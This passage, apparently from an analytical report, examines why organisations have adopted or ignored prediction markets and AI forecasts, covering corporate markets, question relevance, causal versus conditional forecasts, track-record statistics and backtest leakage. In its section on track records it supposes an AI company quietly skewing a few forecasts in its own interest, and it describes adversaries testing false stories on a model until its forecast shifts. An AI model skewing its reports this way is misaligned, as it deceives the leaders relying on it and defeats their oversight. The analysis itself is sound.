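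Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its partnership with the California Institute of Technology did. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes 12 trials between 1996 and 1999, most of them on product sales, each with 7 to 26 active participants. The company had an official forecast for eight of them, and the market came closer in six. But the market was only slightly more accurate on average, missing by about 20% compared with 22% for the official forecasts. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports that a similar betting system, tested later at Intel, beat the official forecast 59% of the time.

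Hewlett-Packard used its official forecast to set sales quotas and pay, which gave staff a reason to conceal what they knew. This supports Hanson's view that forecasts have uses besides prediction. But Chen and Plott also found signs that staff had fed the market's results into the official forecast more than once, so the company didn't simply reject those results.

Cost could explain why many of the markets closed. A question costs between $1,000 and $40,000 in wages if 20 employees, paid $50 to $500 an hour, each spend one to four hours on it. Yagudin and colleagues estimate that the time employees spent on Google's market was worth roughly $1.5 million, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. Somebody also has to write questions precise enough to settle and useful enough to affect a decision. The benefit may be too small for anyone to notice, since a better forecast doesn't increase sales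 by itself, and few managers could tell from experience that their forecasts had become 14% more accurate.

Boredom is another plausible cause. Hewlett-Packard opened its prediction markets at lunchtime and outside working hours to avoid distracting people from their jobs, and got fewer participants than the researchers wanted. People also lose interest when a market stays open a long time with little trading. Google made a third of its questions just for fun to draw people in. Participation can also be unpleasant, because many colleagues lose and the market gives people a reason to hope that a project fails.

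Koch's internal prediction market shows that boredom is avoidable. Of the 58 people invited, 57 took part, averaging 220 trades each without cash prizes. A senior manager in the strategy department started the market, partly to teach colleagues to think in probabilities and face their mistakes. It ran for almost five years within the period studied. But 96% of its questions were about events outside the company, so its forecasts rarely embarrassed anyone there.

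Dan Schwarz, who created Google's 2020 market, argues in the online discussion *The death and life of prediction markets at Google* that forecasting a company's own progress means dealing with the "moral mazes" its managers face, and that forecasting competitors' progress avoids almost all of this. If Hanson is right, markets on outside events should outlive markets on internal projects. Koch fits this pattern, but it was also unusual in having a small, hand-picked group and a senior sponsor.

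Sales of business software are evidence against this explanation. Companies readily buy programs that forecast sales, project schedules and staff turnover, as Yagudin and colleagues note. A manager whose project is late has as much to fear from these programs as from a prediction market. But the programs need no traders, and each additional forecast costs very little. Their success suggests that cost deterred many companies from using prediction markets, even if politics deterred some others.

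Yagudin and colleagues are much more certain that the markets failed to catch on than of why. Fear of exposure probably explains some of the four shutdowns, but the loss of a sponsor better explains what happened at Google and Hewlett-Packard. Government may be different. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* cites research that lists bureaucratic politics among the main reasons intelligence agencies have not adopted such systems.

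Hanson and the companies may also both have been right. A reader on Econlib (2011) argued that if accurate forecasts make managers less respected, the organisation may lose more from this than it gains from better plans. A company that refused the forecasts would then not lose out to its competitors. This is plausible when the gain in accuracy is as small as it was at Hewlett-Packard, but much less so when a forecast could stop a doomed project before the company has spent most of the money.

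### Whether AI removes the threat

AI forecasts avoid some of what made prediction markets awkward. No junior employee beats the boss in a public ranking, and nobody wins money when a colleague's project fails. A leader can ask a question privately, change her plans and take the credit. This protects her ego, and it may protect her from blame if nobody else knows she asked.

Forecasts are hardest to keep private when they concern a company's internal matters, which is also where they are most threatening. Prediction markets drew on what employees knew but hadn't told their managers. An AI system can read public information about a rival's product, but it can't tell that the company's own launch is in trouble unless someone gives it internal reports or lets it question the staff. Giving it that access usually involves other people and may leave a record that the forecast existed.

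Other people can also ask an AI system about the leader's plans. When a forecast cost tens of thousands of dollars, a minister could be fairly sure that the opposition hadn't bought one. Now a journalist, a rival or a board member can get one for a few dollars before the decision is made, and publish it if the decision turns out badly. In Asterisk, Schwarz suggests that public prediction markets could hold political and business leaders to account for their claims, though he sees no evidence that anyone is paying attention to the markets that do this. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme, while the markets put the chance of one that week at 58%. It later emerged that seven American bombers were already on their way, and the published odds made it hard for an expert to claim that nobody had foreseen the strike.

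Keeping a forecast private does little to help a leader hold a coalition together. Suppose a minister learns from an AI system that her flagship railway has a 10% chance of opening on time. If she keeps this to herself, her allies will go on defending the original date. If she tells them, the forecast threatens the project just as much as a warning from her own engineers would. She might still benefit from knowing early, since she could quietly revise the schedule before anyone else raised the problem, or prepare someone else to take the blame.

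AI will help to settle the argument between Hanson and his critics, because it removes most of the burdens that ended the corporate prediction markets. It needs no traders, prizes or lunchtime sessions. If companies dropped the markets mainly because they were expensive and boring, they should now ask AI to forecast their own projects as readily as their competitors'. If they use it to forecast rivals' launches but avoid asking about their own, fear of the answer will be the more likely explanation.

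## The case that forecasts answer questions leaders are not asking

Some leaders don't object to AI forecasts or feel threatened by them, but still don't find them useful. People who sell forecasting to governments and companies often say that this, not inaccuracy, limits its use. The founder of Cultivate Labs, which has worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks, recalls clients leaving because too few employees took part or because senior leaders ignored the results, but none leaving because the predictions weren't accurate enough. A seller has an obvious reason to remember it that way. The founder blames office politics, much as Hanson does, while others in the business say the forecasts answer questions leaders aren't asking.

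In 2026 the executive director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation that trains British officials, argued that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so forecasters give them precise answers to questions they never asked. The director had once led the Treasury team responsible for the economic response to the war in Ukraine. People building AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, had told the director that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

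The director also says that a minister's private office, which checks papers before the minister sees them, will probably send back any paper containing a raw percentage as too technical. Research on intelligence agencies has likewise found that decision-makers there have little interest in probability estimates.

The director thinks a number is useful mainly because it exposes disagreement. Two advisers can agree that a ceasefire is "likely" when one means 55% and the other 95%, and nobody notices until they write the figures down. At a conference described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026), Philip Tetlock said experts use "a distinct possibility" for anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. On this view, a forecast only has to be roughly right. I think this slightly understates the value of accuracy, because once the advisers discover they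 are 40 points apart, someone has to decide which of them to believe, and a track record would help.

### Questions that are easy to score

Michael Story, who worked on the research project that identified the superforecasters, explains in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* how contests distort the choice of questions. Contestants want a fair game, so organisers need questions with a fixed date and unambiguous rules. His example is whether North Korea will test-launch an intercontinental missile that flies more than 900 miles before 31 October 2024. Leaders instead want to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it.

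A system that only answers narrow questions also can't warn anyone about a danger they haven't thought of. Story says his superforecaster friends worked out many useful things early in the pandemic, but mostly shared them on Twitter and in private briefings, not through forecasting platforms.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) says the primary qualities of a good question for testing AI are that it separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, can be answered soon, and has a probability that isn't close to 0% or 100%. It treats relevance to decisions as secondary, because usefulness depends on who is deciding. These priorities are sensible for a test, but they exclude much of what governments worry about, such as a disaster with a 1% chance or a policy that takes ten years to work.

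The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving asks for "action-guiding" forecasts in its *Request for Proposals*. Most people wouldn't know what to do differently after learning that a candidate's chance of winning an election had risen from 45% to 60%. An estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful to someone deciding what tax to set.

Irrelevance may not be the main obstacle. Story and the executive director both come from the Swift Centre, which offers briefings and workshops as an alternative to contests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Some questions that are easy to score are also useful. The shipping company's question about the strait was useful because its director already knew her options and what each would cost. The founder of Cultivate Labs has also watched organisations ignore accurate forecasts of product demand, launch dates and budget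 overruns, all of which clearly mattered to them.

### From a missile test to a policy

Suppose an AI system gives a 70% chance that a hostile neighbour will test a missile by 31 October. A navy can use that figure directly to decide whether to keep a tracking ship at sea until then, but a foreign minister deciding what to do about the missile programme needs to know much more than that.

She first needs options, and her officials suggest waiting, holding a military exercise with an ally, or offering talks. She also needs forecasts of the outcomes she cares about under each option. A test is alarming but harms nobody, so she asks for the chances of an armed clash and of an agreed freeze on testing. The figures below are invented.

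| Option | Missile test by 31 October | Armed clash within a year | Freeze on testing within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70% | 4% | 5% |
| Military exercise | 60% | 6% | 5% |
| Offer talks | 70% | 3% | 15% |

Of the options, the exercise is the most likely to prevent a test by 31 October but also the least likely to prevent a clash. A minister would choose it if she judged her options only by whether a test happens by that date, which is the easiest question to score.

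She still has to decide how much each outcome matters, and no forecaster can do that for her. Say she counts a clash as a loss of 200 points and a freeze as a gain of 20:

- wait: −(0.04 × 200) + (0.05 × 20) = −7
- military exercise: −(0.06 × 200) + (0.05 × 20) = −11
- offer talks: −(0.03 × 200) + (0.15 × 20) = −3

Talks come out 4 points ahead of waiting. But offering talks might offend the ally or seem to reward threats, so the minister should offer them only if she thinks that harm is smaller than the 4-point advantage. Two ministers who believe every figure in the table can therefore make different decisions. Neither needs the original 70% to decide, though AI forecasters have earned their records mostly on questions of that kind.

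### Who thinks of the questions

One strategist, whose job is to think about the future for decision-makers, argued in 2026 that forecasting is good at testing ideas but doesn't generate them. By the time anyone asks for a probability, someone has already decided what matters, often without noticing. When companies were bidding for the media group Warner, prediction markets gave odds on who would win, but a big shareholder such as BlackRock cared more about how the deal would affect its investments.

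The strategist wants leaders to build their own model of what drives events and where they could intervene, and then test it with forecasts. In consultants' experience, people who have built a model regard it as theirs and are more likely to act on it, but this claim doesn't rest on experiments. A leader's own model may also be badly wrong. Still, leaders have a reason to want more than a number, because someone who predicts well doesn't necessarily understand the world, as the computer scientist Recht (2026) points out in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*.

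AI might help at this earlier stage too. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested whether language models can find cruxes, smaller questions whose answers would change the forecast on a larger one. If the larger question is whether the United States will have a recession within two years, a crux might be whether investment in AI data centres will stall in the next six months. The researchers define a crux's value of information as the uncertainty that its answer should remove, on average:

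Value of information = H(*p*) − [*q* × H(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) × H(*p*₀)]

Here *p* is the current probability of a recession, *q* is the probability that the answer to the crux is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of a recession after a yes and after a no. H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the probability is 0% or 100% to 1 when it is 50%. Suppose the probability of a recession is 50%, and yes and no are equally likely answers to the crux. If a yes would raise the probability of a recession to 80% and a no would lower it to 20%, the crux is worth 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. If neither answer would change the forecast, the crux is worth 0 bits.

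Eight models proposed cruxes, smaller questions whose answers should change the forecast on a larger one, for 293 questions from Polymarket. Dai and colleagues then measured how much the market price moved when each answer became known. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments. Scores correlated closely with the models' general ability (0.90), so newer models will probably do better. However, the researchers gave the models the larger question each time, and the officials whom the Swift Centre's director describes don't have one.

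Popular forecasting questions are easy to improve on. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find informative questions about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to its paper *Conditional Trees*, the average question from this process that would resolve in 2030 was nine times more informative than the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Only eight superforecasters supplied the estimates, so the true ratio could be quite different.

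### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Once the minister has her options, an AI system can fill in her table cheaply and could do the same for a thousand variations. Companies already sell such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a feature that makes two forecasts together, one if a condition is met and one if it isn't, so that they stay consistent.

AI is less proven at conditional forecasting than at ordinary forecasting. In November 2026 Alexander wrote that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested it about a year earlier and found that the models did significantly worse, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a condition. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether current systems were better or worse at it than the average smart person, but hoped to have a better measure within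 a few months.

Leaders usually want to know what would happen if they took a particular action, and even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer that question. A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), gives the probability of outcome Y across all the futures in which X happens, whatever the reason, and that reason may itself affect Y. A causal forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), estimates what would happen if the leader brought X about. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, for example, judges disaster policy by the harm it avoids, such as the difference between 100,000 deaths and 4,000.

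FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how misleading the conditional version can be. Its author asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages, depending on whether the United States passed a law by the end of 2026 to pause the training of the most advanced AI. The model's estimates were about 62% if the law passed and 8% if it didn't. It had put the chance of the law passing at 1.5%, and its reasoning was that Congress would pass it only after a severe shock, which would also make huge damages likely. A legislator who saw only the two conditional estimates might conclude that the law itself would cause disasters.

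The following invented counts, for 10,000 possible futures, match those percentages. In 500 of the futures, a shock happens before Congress decides.

| | Disasters if the law passes | Disasters if it does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with a shock | 92 of 120 (77%) | 323 of 380 (85%) |
| Futures without a shock | 1 of 30 (3%) | 474 of 9,470 (5%) |
| All futures | 93 of 150 (62%) | 797 of 9,850 (8%) |

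The law makes a disaster less likely whether or not there is a shock. It looks dangerous in the bottom row only because most of the futures in which it passes also contain a shock. To estimate the law's own effect, an analyst would weight the first two rows by how common shocks are overall, 5% and 95%:

- with the law: 0.05 × 77% + 0.95 × 3% ≈ 7%
- without the law: 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 9%

On these numbers, the law cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. The conditional forecasts are also correct, yet the forecast risk is 54 points higher if the law passes than if it doesn't.

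The same method works with more than one background condition. Alexander suggests asking AI for a forecast under every combination of the conditions that might matter. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through but feasible for AI. The answer will still be misleading if the list omits an important common cause, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well the approach works.

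FutureSearch's simpler solution is to tell its system to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, and to forecast the outcome of each option as a separate hypothetical. The company thinks this produces causal forecasts when a specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily undo the decision. Someone awarding a grant usually meets these conditions, but a cabinet that shares the decision, postpones it and may reverse it next year does not. FutureSearch judges the method by reading the system's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a score.

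### Testing forecasts of what a decision would do

Causal forecasts are hard to score because we see only the outcome of the option leaders choose. If a minister waits instead of opening talks, nobody will ever find out what the talks would have achieved.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. The researchers copied a saved game, made one change, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and let the altered game continue. All nine models in the comparison forecast the altered game better, on average, when they knew about the change. Lee and colleagues present this as a demonstration, and unlike foreign governments, the game's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules.

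Randomised trials provide better evidence, because the experimenters decide who gets the treatment. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans for economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of the effects. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much an outcome typically varies), compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect found in the other papers. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of them did.

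This is strong evidence that AI can forecast some causal effects, including those of interventions a government might fund. Vivalt also found that forecasts were more accurate when the study plans were longer, so a leader who explains her options in detail may get better answers. But the trials tested well-defined programmes on many people, so the results may not carry over to a one-off decision such as a foreign minister's offer of talks.

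### What people learn by forecasting

A minister who gets every figure in her table from AI might still miss what she would gain by making the forecasts herself. Harford compares this to having a language model write an essay, which, however good, spares the person the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. He also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, which found that people tend to become less politically polarised when they compete in forecasting tournaments, and he guesses that nobody forecasts well with a closed mind.

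Leaders can use both the process and the AI system. The minister's officials could each fill in the table themselves, compare it with the AI system's version, and spend the meeting on the cells where the figures differ most. That would take an afternoon instead of five minutes, so she would probably do it only for important decisions.

### The 2026 dispute over funding

In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on the platform Manifold called on effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it without a clear case of it improving a decision. Other charities they support can count the hens they have freed from cages or the lives they have saved from malaria. The critic attributes the funding to forecasting being a fun game that has become part of the movement's culture.

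Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March, although it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. A month earlier, it had told people applying for grants to build AI forecasting and reasoning tools that it would fund fewer projects than planned.

*Forecasting is not overrated*, a reply to the critic, puts Coefficient Giving's spending at about $50 million over nearly a decade and argues that the money built free public infrastructure comparable to Wikipedia. Its author says tens of thousands of people get information from forecasting sites every day, which is a real benefit but doesn't show that anyone running a government or company uses the sites. The author agrees with the critic that spending tens of millions of dollars more would probably bring a poor return.

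The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the influence is private. The institute says it has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their systems and advised senior US national security officials, but can't publish the details. In one public example, forecasters in its tournament predicted that AI would soon do as well as possible on most existing tests. The institute was told that this prediction helped prompt Coefficient Giving to seek proposals for better tests. The chief executive admits that the impact so far is far from what the institute's founders might have hoped for. But he or she expects AI to help, because policy researchers will be able to ask their exact questions and upload confidential documents.

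Secrecy is a plausible explanation, since governments rarely publish the advice they receive, but outsiders can't check it. Even proof that a forecast influenced a decision wouldn't show that the decision improved. An economist who joined the dispute knew of no randomised trials of how forecasts affect decisions, and was working on one.

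## The case that a good record does not by itself justify trust in the next forecast

A leader who wants accurate forecasts and knows which questions to ask can still have good reasons to doubt the answers. A track record is only a sample of past forecasts. It may be too small to separate skill from luck, and it may include few questions like the one she now faces.

### How many questions a record needs

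Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is 0.01 better than another's on average. The difference varies widely between questions, because each forecaster does much better on some of them. Say its standard deviation is 0.2. After *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is 1.96 × 0.2 / √*n*. To shrink that margin to 0.01, researchers need

*n* = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,500 questions

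Even then, a true lead of 0.01 would be statistically significant only about half the time, because luck lowers the measured lead as often as it raises it. Researchers would need about 3,100 questions to detect the lead four times out of five.

A gap of 0.01 is worth detecting because it equals seven or eight months of progress at the 2025 rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that language models were improving by about 0.016 a year in 2025.

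Larger gaps take far fewer questions to detect. On ForecastBench (2025), 498 questions were enough to show that superforecasters, who scored 0.096, were better than the public, who scored 0.121. But the best AI systems and the best people are now much closer than that. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put the professionals' lead over the bots at 1.25 points, with a margin of error from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

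The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and political questions often aren't. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system forecasting American politics in 2025 from September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. If 1,500 questions fall into groups of ten, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.2, they carry only as much information as about 540 independent questions (1,500 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)).

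Forecasters can also gain by gambling when many questions depend on the same event, such as an election. If the election is a coin flip, an honest forecaster allows for both possible winners, while one that treats either winner as certain has a 50% chance of an excellent score on all the questions that depend on the result. If enough forecasters in a contest gamble this way, one of them will probably finish first, so the system at the top of a leaderboard is likely to be worse than its score suggests.

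Dominus shows how much the number of entrants matters. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did significantly worse than the market price in their instructions, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have passed the test for beating the market price if it had been the only entrant.

### Rare disasters

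Leaders often most want warning of rare events, for which a track record is least informative. Suppose a company can spend $200,000 to protect a factory from a disaster that would cost it $10 million. Protection pays if the chance of disaster is above 2%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 3%, so the company needs to know which to believe. It looks at 100 similar cases in which the first forecaster also said 1% and the second also said 3%.

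| Disasters in 100 cases | Probability if the true chance is 1% | Probability if the true chance is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 23% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% |

If two disasters happened, the company would learn almost nothing about which forecaster was right. Exactly one disaster, as the first forecaster predicted, would still happen 15% of the time if the second forecaster were right.

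If the true chance is 3%, the forecaster who says 1% has a Brier score that is worse by an average of only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004 than one who says 3%. That is 25 times smaller than the 0.01 gap above, and detecting it would take about 1,100 independent cases. A researcher could find that many for coups by counting every country in every year, but not for nuclear war.

An average score can favour a forecaster who misses disasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but guesses on the coin flips scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another knows only that the rare events happen 5% of the time, but scores 0.15 on the coin flips instead of the 0.25 from guessing, which gives an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, though a government would probably prefer the first.

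### Different questions, and prices in the instructions

ForecastBench's finding that AI has caught up with superforecasters is based on scores from different questions. AI entries have answered up to 3,076 market questions, none of which are among the 57 that superforecasters answered. The benchmark's correction for difficulty is fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, and Dominus found that it isn't. This objection is sound in principle but makes little difference here, because correcting for the problem improves the superforecasters' margin over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

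Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The company says teams consistently outperform individuals. If so, the benchmark understates the accuracy a leader could get by hiring a good human team.

A more serious problem for a leader is that ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price to start from. On market questions, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The human forecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. A minister who asks whether a coalition partner will leave next month usually has no such price to give the system.

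Better AI systems seem to rely less on market prices. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked AI agents 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026, let them search only for material published before that date, and blocked prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions that had a Polymarket price, the leading agents matched the market, and the best three scored slightly above it. This is good evidence that they can forecast without copying the market, though 54 questions are far too few to rank them against it.

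### Tests on past events

Wang and colleagues' test is a backtest, in which a system forecasts events whose outcomes the researchers already know. Backtests give results in a day, but the answer can leak into the test. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although that date became politically important only in 2021. The choice of question can also leak the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks a system to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. If the system knows that the year is 2025 and that the answer is already settled, it can work out that she died, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

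A model's training data may also include the outcome, and even partial recall of it greatly improves the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a model whose forecast moves a fraction *w* of the way from what it would have been without this knowledge to the true outcome. This reduces its Brier score by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). Suppose the event happened and the forecast without leakage was 30%, which scores 0.49. Moving halfway to the outcome raises the forecast to 65% and cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.12.

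Researchers usually look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training ended, but Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. Four of five leading models failed it even on questions that were all settled after their training, because models know more about the period just before their training ended and so forecast the months right after it better than later ones. Using better methods, Zhang and Stadie found one likely case of leakage among leading models and no significant leakage in five others. Leakage is therefore a reason to ask how a company tested its system, but not to dismiss every backtest.

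Live contests avoid leakage but produce results slowly. In *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Schwarz points out that a year-long tournament is a good guide to which people are best today, because people don't change much in a year, but for AI it shows which system was best a year ago. By the time a system has a long live record, its maker has probably replaced the model behind it. The new model is usually better, but the record doesn't cover its forecasts.

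### From tested questions to untested ones

Even a large and honest record covers only certain kinds of question. In ForecastBench's original question bank, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflict and followed a few templates. Half of its market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider them nearly settled. One market question asked whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. A system could do very well on these questions and still be no help in forecasting a secret negotiation or the effects of a new kind of weapon.

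Long-range forecasts are harder to test because their outcomes take so long to arrive. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. Three years later, the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 near-term questions, on which the two groups were about equally accurate. With the same spread as in the earlier example, 38 questions leave a margin of error of about 0.06, and accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts for 2100.

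Skill in forecasting one field sometimes fails to carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a 2021 essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what the world would be like in 2026. He was right about much of the technology, including that chatbots would become agents and how much they would cost to train. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. This is one person's essay, but someone who trusted his political forecasts because of his record on technology would have been misled.

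For AI systems themselves, the best-documented case is forecasting AI progress, where the error is in the opposite direction. Both human and AI forecasters with good records on other subjects have repeatedly underestimated that progress. One such miss could be bad luck, but misses in the same direction year after year suggest that their methods don't suit the subject. Alexander reports, however, that some experts doubt there is anything unusual to explain.

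Schwarz says that one of the best human forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to AI on ordinary near-term questions but to have a huge edge in a world that advanced AI has transformed. Schwarz disagrees, but he admits that this is hard to test and adds that people aren't particularly good at imagining such a world either.

### Brenner's case against the AI oracle

Some critics doubt that AI could ever earn trust on the questions that matter most to governments. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Joel Brenner (2026) argues that AI won't prevent strategic surprises such as the attack on Pearl Harbor. Brenner once headed US counterintelligence policy, so he knows secret intelligence work better than most forecasting researchers do. Most of the premises of his argument also count against human judgment.

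The first argument is that AI systems lack the data they need, because countries like North Korea are hard to spy on and classification rules keep secrets out of the systems. The difficulty of spying limits human analysts too. But a minister who reads secret reports has information that a public AI system lacks, which is a good reason to give its forecasts less weight. She would lose that advantage if her government ran the system on the same reports.

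Brenner also expects adversaries to feed AI false information, which AI itself has made easy to produce. People fall for deception too, but AI may be more exposed in one respect, because an enemy can buy access to the same model and test false stories on it until one changes the forecast. It couldn't run those tests on the minister's analysts.

He also warns that AI learns only from the past. Before the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. CIA analysts had no photographs and wrongly concluded that there were no offensive missiles on the island, because the Soviet Union had never done such a thing. AI forecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened, so they could easily repeat the mistake, although the analysts made it without AI. Even a forecast of a 10% chance of missiles would have been a reason to resume the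 flights.

Several of Brenner's other examples are plainly human failures. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal. These cases are better reasons to doubt a leader's certainty than an AI forecast, though Brenner is right that AI can't persuade someone whose mind is closed.

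His point about opponents is stronger. He writes that carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, but governments react to one another's moves. He cites Handel's paradox, that the riskier an attack seems, the less anyone expects it, and the less risky it becomes. This makes war hard for anyone to predict. Selling the same forecasts to everyone may make it harder, since an attacker can use the defender's AI system to find the move it rates least likely.

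Finally, Brenner argues that the future is open, and that tiny differences in conditions can lead to very different outcomes. This limits every forecaster, and probabilities are a sensible way to express the resulting uncertainty. He goes too far in calling the future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification", because the best forecasters regularly beat uninformed guessing on political questions. In his academic article on the same subject, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, he accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting.

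### When everyone asks the same model

Brenner expects competing AI systems to disagree, and thinks surprise would become more likely if a government's systems did agree. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose three agencies each miss 20% of crises. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same crisis only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they all use the same model, they miss it together 20% of the time. Each agency has the same 20% miss rate in both cases, so a leader can't discover the shared errors by checking the records one at a time.

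Using different models may not help much if they all read the same news. Wang and colleagues examined the errors of agents built on eight models and found that one recurring error was following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. Human advisers also read the same newspapers and influence one another, so their errors aren't independent either. But an organisation that replaces several analysts with one AI system could lose some of the disagreement that would have warned it.

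### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts affect the events they predict, so their accuracy is a poor guide to whether a leader should want them. Suppose a bank's customers panic whenever a trusted AI system puts its chance of failing above 20%. The bank has a 5% chance of failing if they stay calm and a 90% chance if they panic. A forecast of 5% would keep them calm, and a forecast of 90% would make them rush to withdraw their money, so either forecast would be correct once published. The system could have a perfect record with either one, even though publishing the 90% forecast would probably destroy the bank.

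A warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of happening if a border is weakly defended and a 10% chance if the government reinforces it, and the government reinforces it whenever the published forecast is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% then lowers the chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%, so no single published figure can be right. A warning that prevents an attack will also look like an error in the track record. The forecaster can avoid the contradiction by publishing a conditional forecast for each government response.

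Harford observes that people often make predictions in order to shape the future, and he is uneasy that the world's most powerful companies control the systems that may soon make those predictions. He quotes Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy*, who argues that nobody can be certain where another person will be tomorrow without forcing them to go there. A company gains more power to make its forecasts come true as more people act on them.

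A track record offers little protection against a company that skews a few forecasts in its own interest. In a hypothetical case, a company gives its honest estimate on 495 of 500 questions, but on five that affect its own business it says 60% when it believes 40%. If its honest estimates are right, each false answer worsens the expected Brier score for that question by 0.2² = 0.04. The average over all 500 questions worsens by only 0.0004, which is far too little for anyone to notice. Human advisers have interests too, but one adviser seldom advises thousands of governments and companies at once, as an AI company could.

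### Compared with what?

A leader who ignores an AI forecast still relies on a forecast, usually her own. De Neufville points out that people implicitly forecast what is likely to happen whenever they make a decision. Most leaders have never scored those forecasts, and when Tetlock scored eminent experts, they barely beat chance. Small samples, unfamiliar questions and deceptive opponents make an AI system's record less convincing, but they weaken the case for unscored intuition even more.

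Good Judgment has proposed a contest that would address many of these doubts. Decision-makers in government and business would nominate questions with short and long time horizons, and human and AI forecasters would update their answers on a public dashboard. Until someone runs the contest, leaders have to judge how far the existing records apply to their own questions.

The shipping company's director can allow for that doubt without ignoring the forecast. She had put the chance that the strait will close at 5%, the AI system's forecast is 15%, and rerouting pays if the chance is above 10%. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the system's record carries over to this question, and would fall back on her own estimate if it doesn't. Her combined estimate is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 12%, so she should still reroute. She should keep her ships on course only if she thinks the record is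 more likely than not to be irrelevant. She might have reason to think so if she has private information about the strait, or if whoever might close it is reading the same forecast.

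## Intelligence agencies and the accurate forecasts they did not use

For ten years, US intelligence agencies had their own numerical forecasts with a good track record, and they hardly used them. This is the closest precedent for offering AI forecasts to a government. Because crowds of people made the predictions, not AI, the episode also helps to separate distrust of machines from a more general reluctance to use forecasts.

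### The classified market and the ACE tournament

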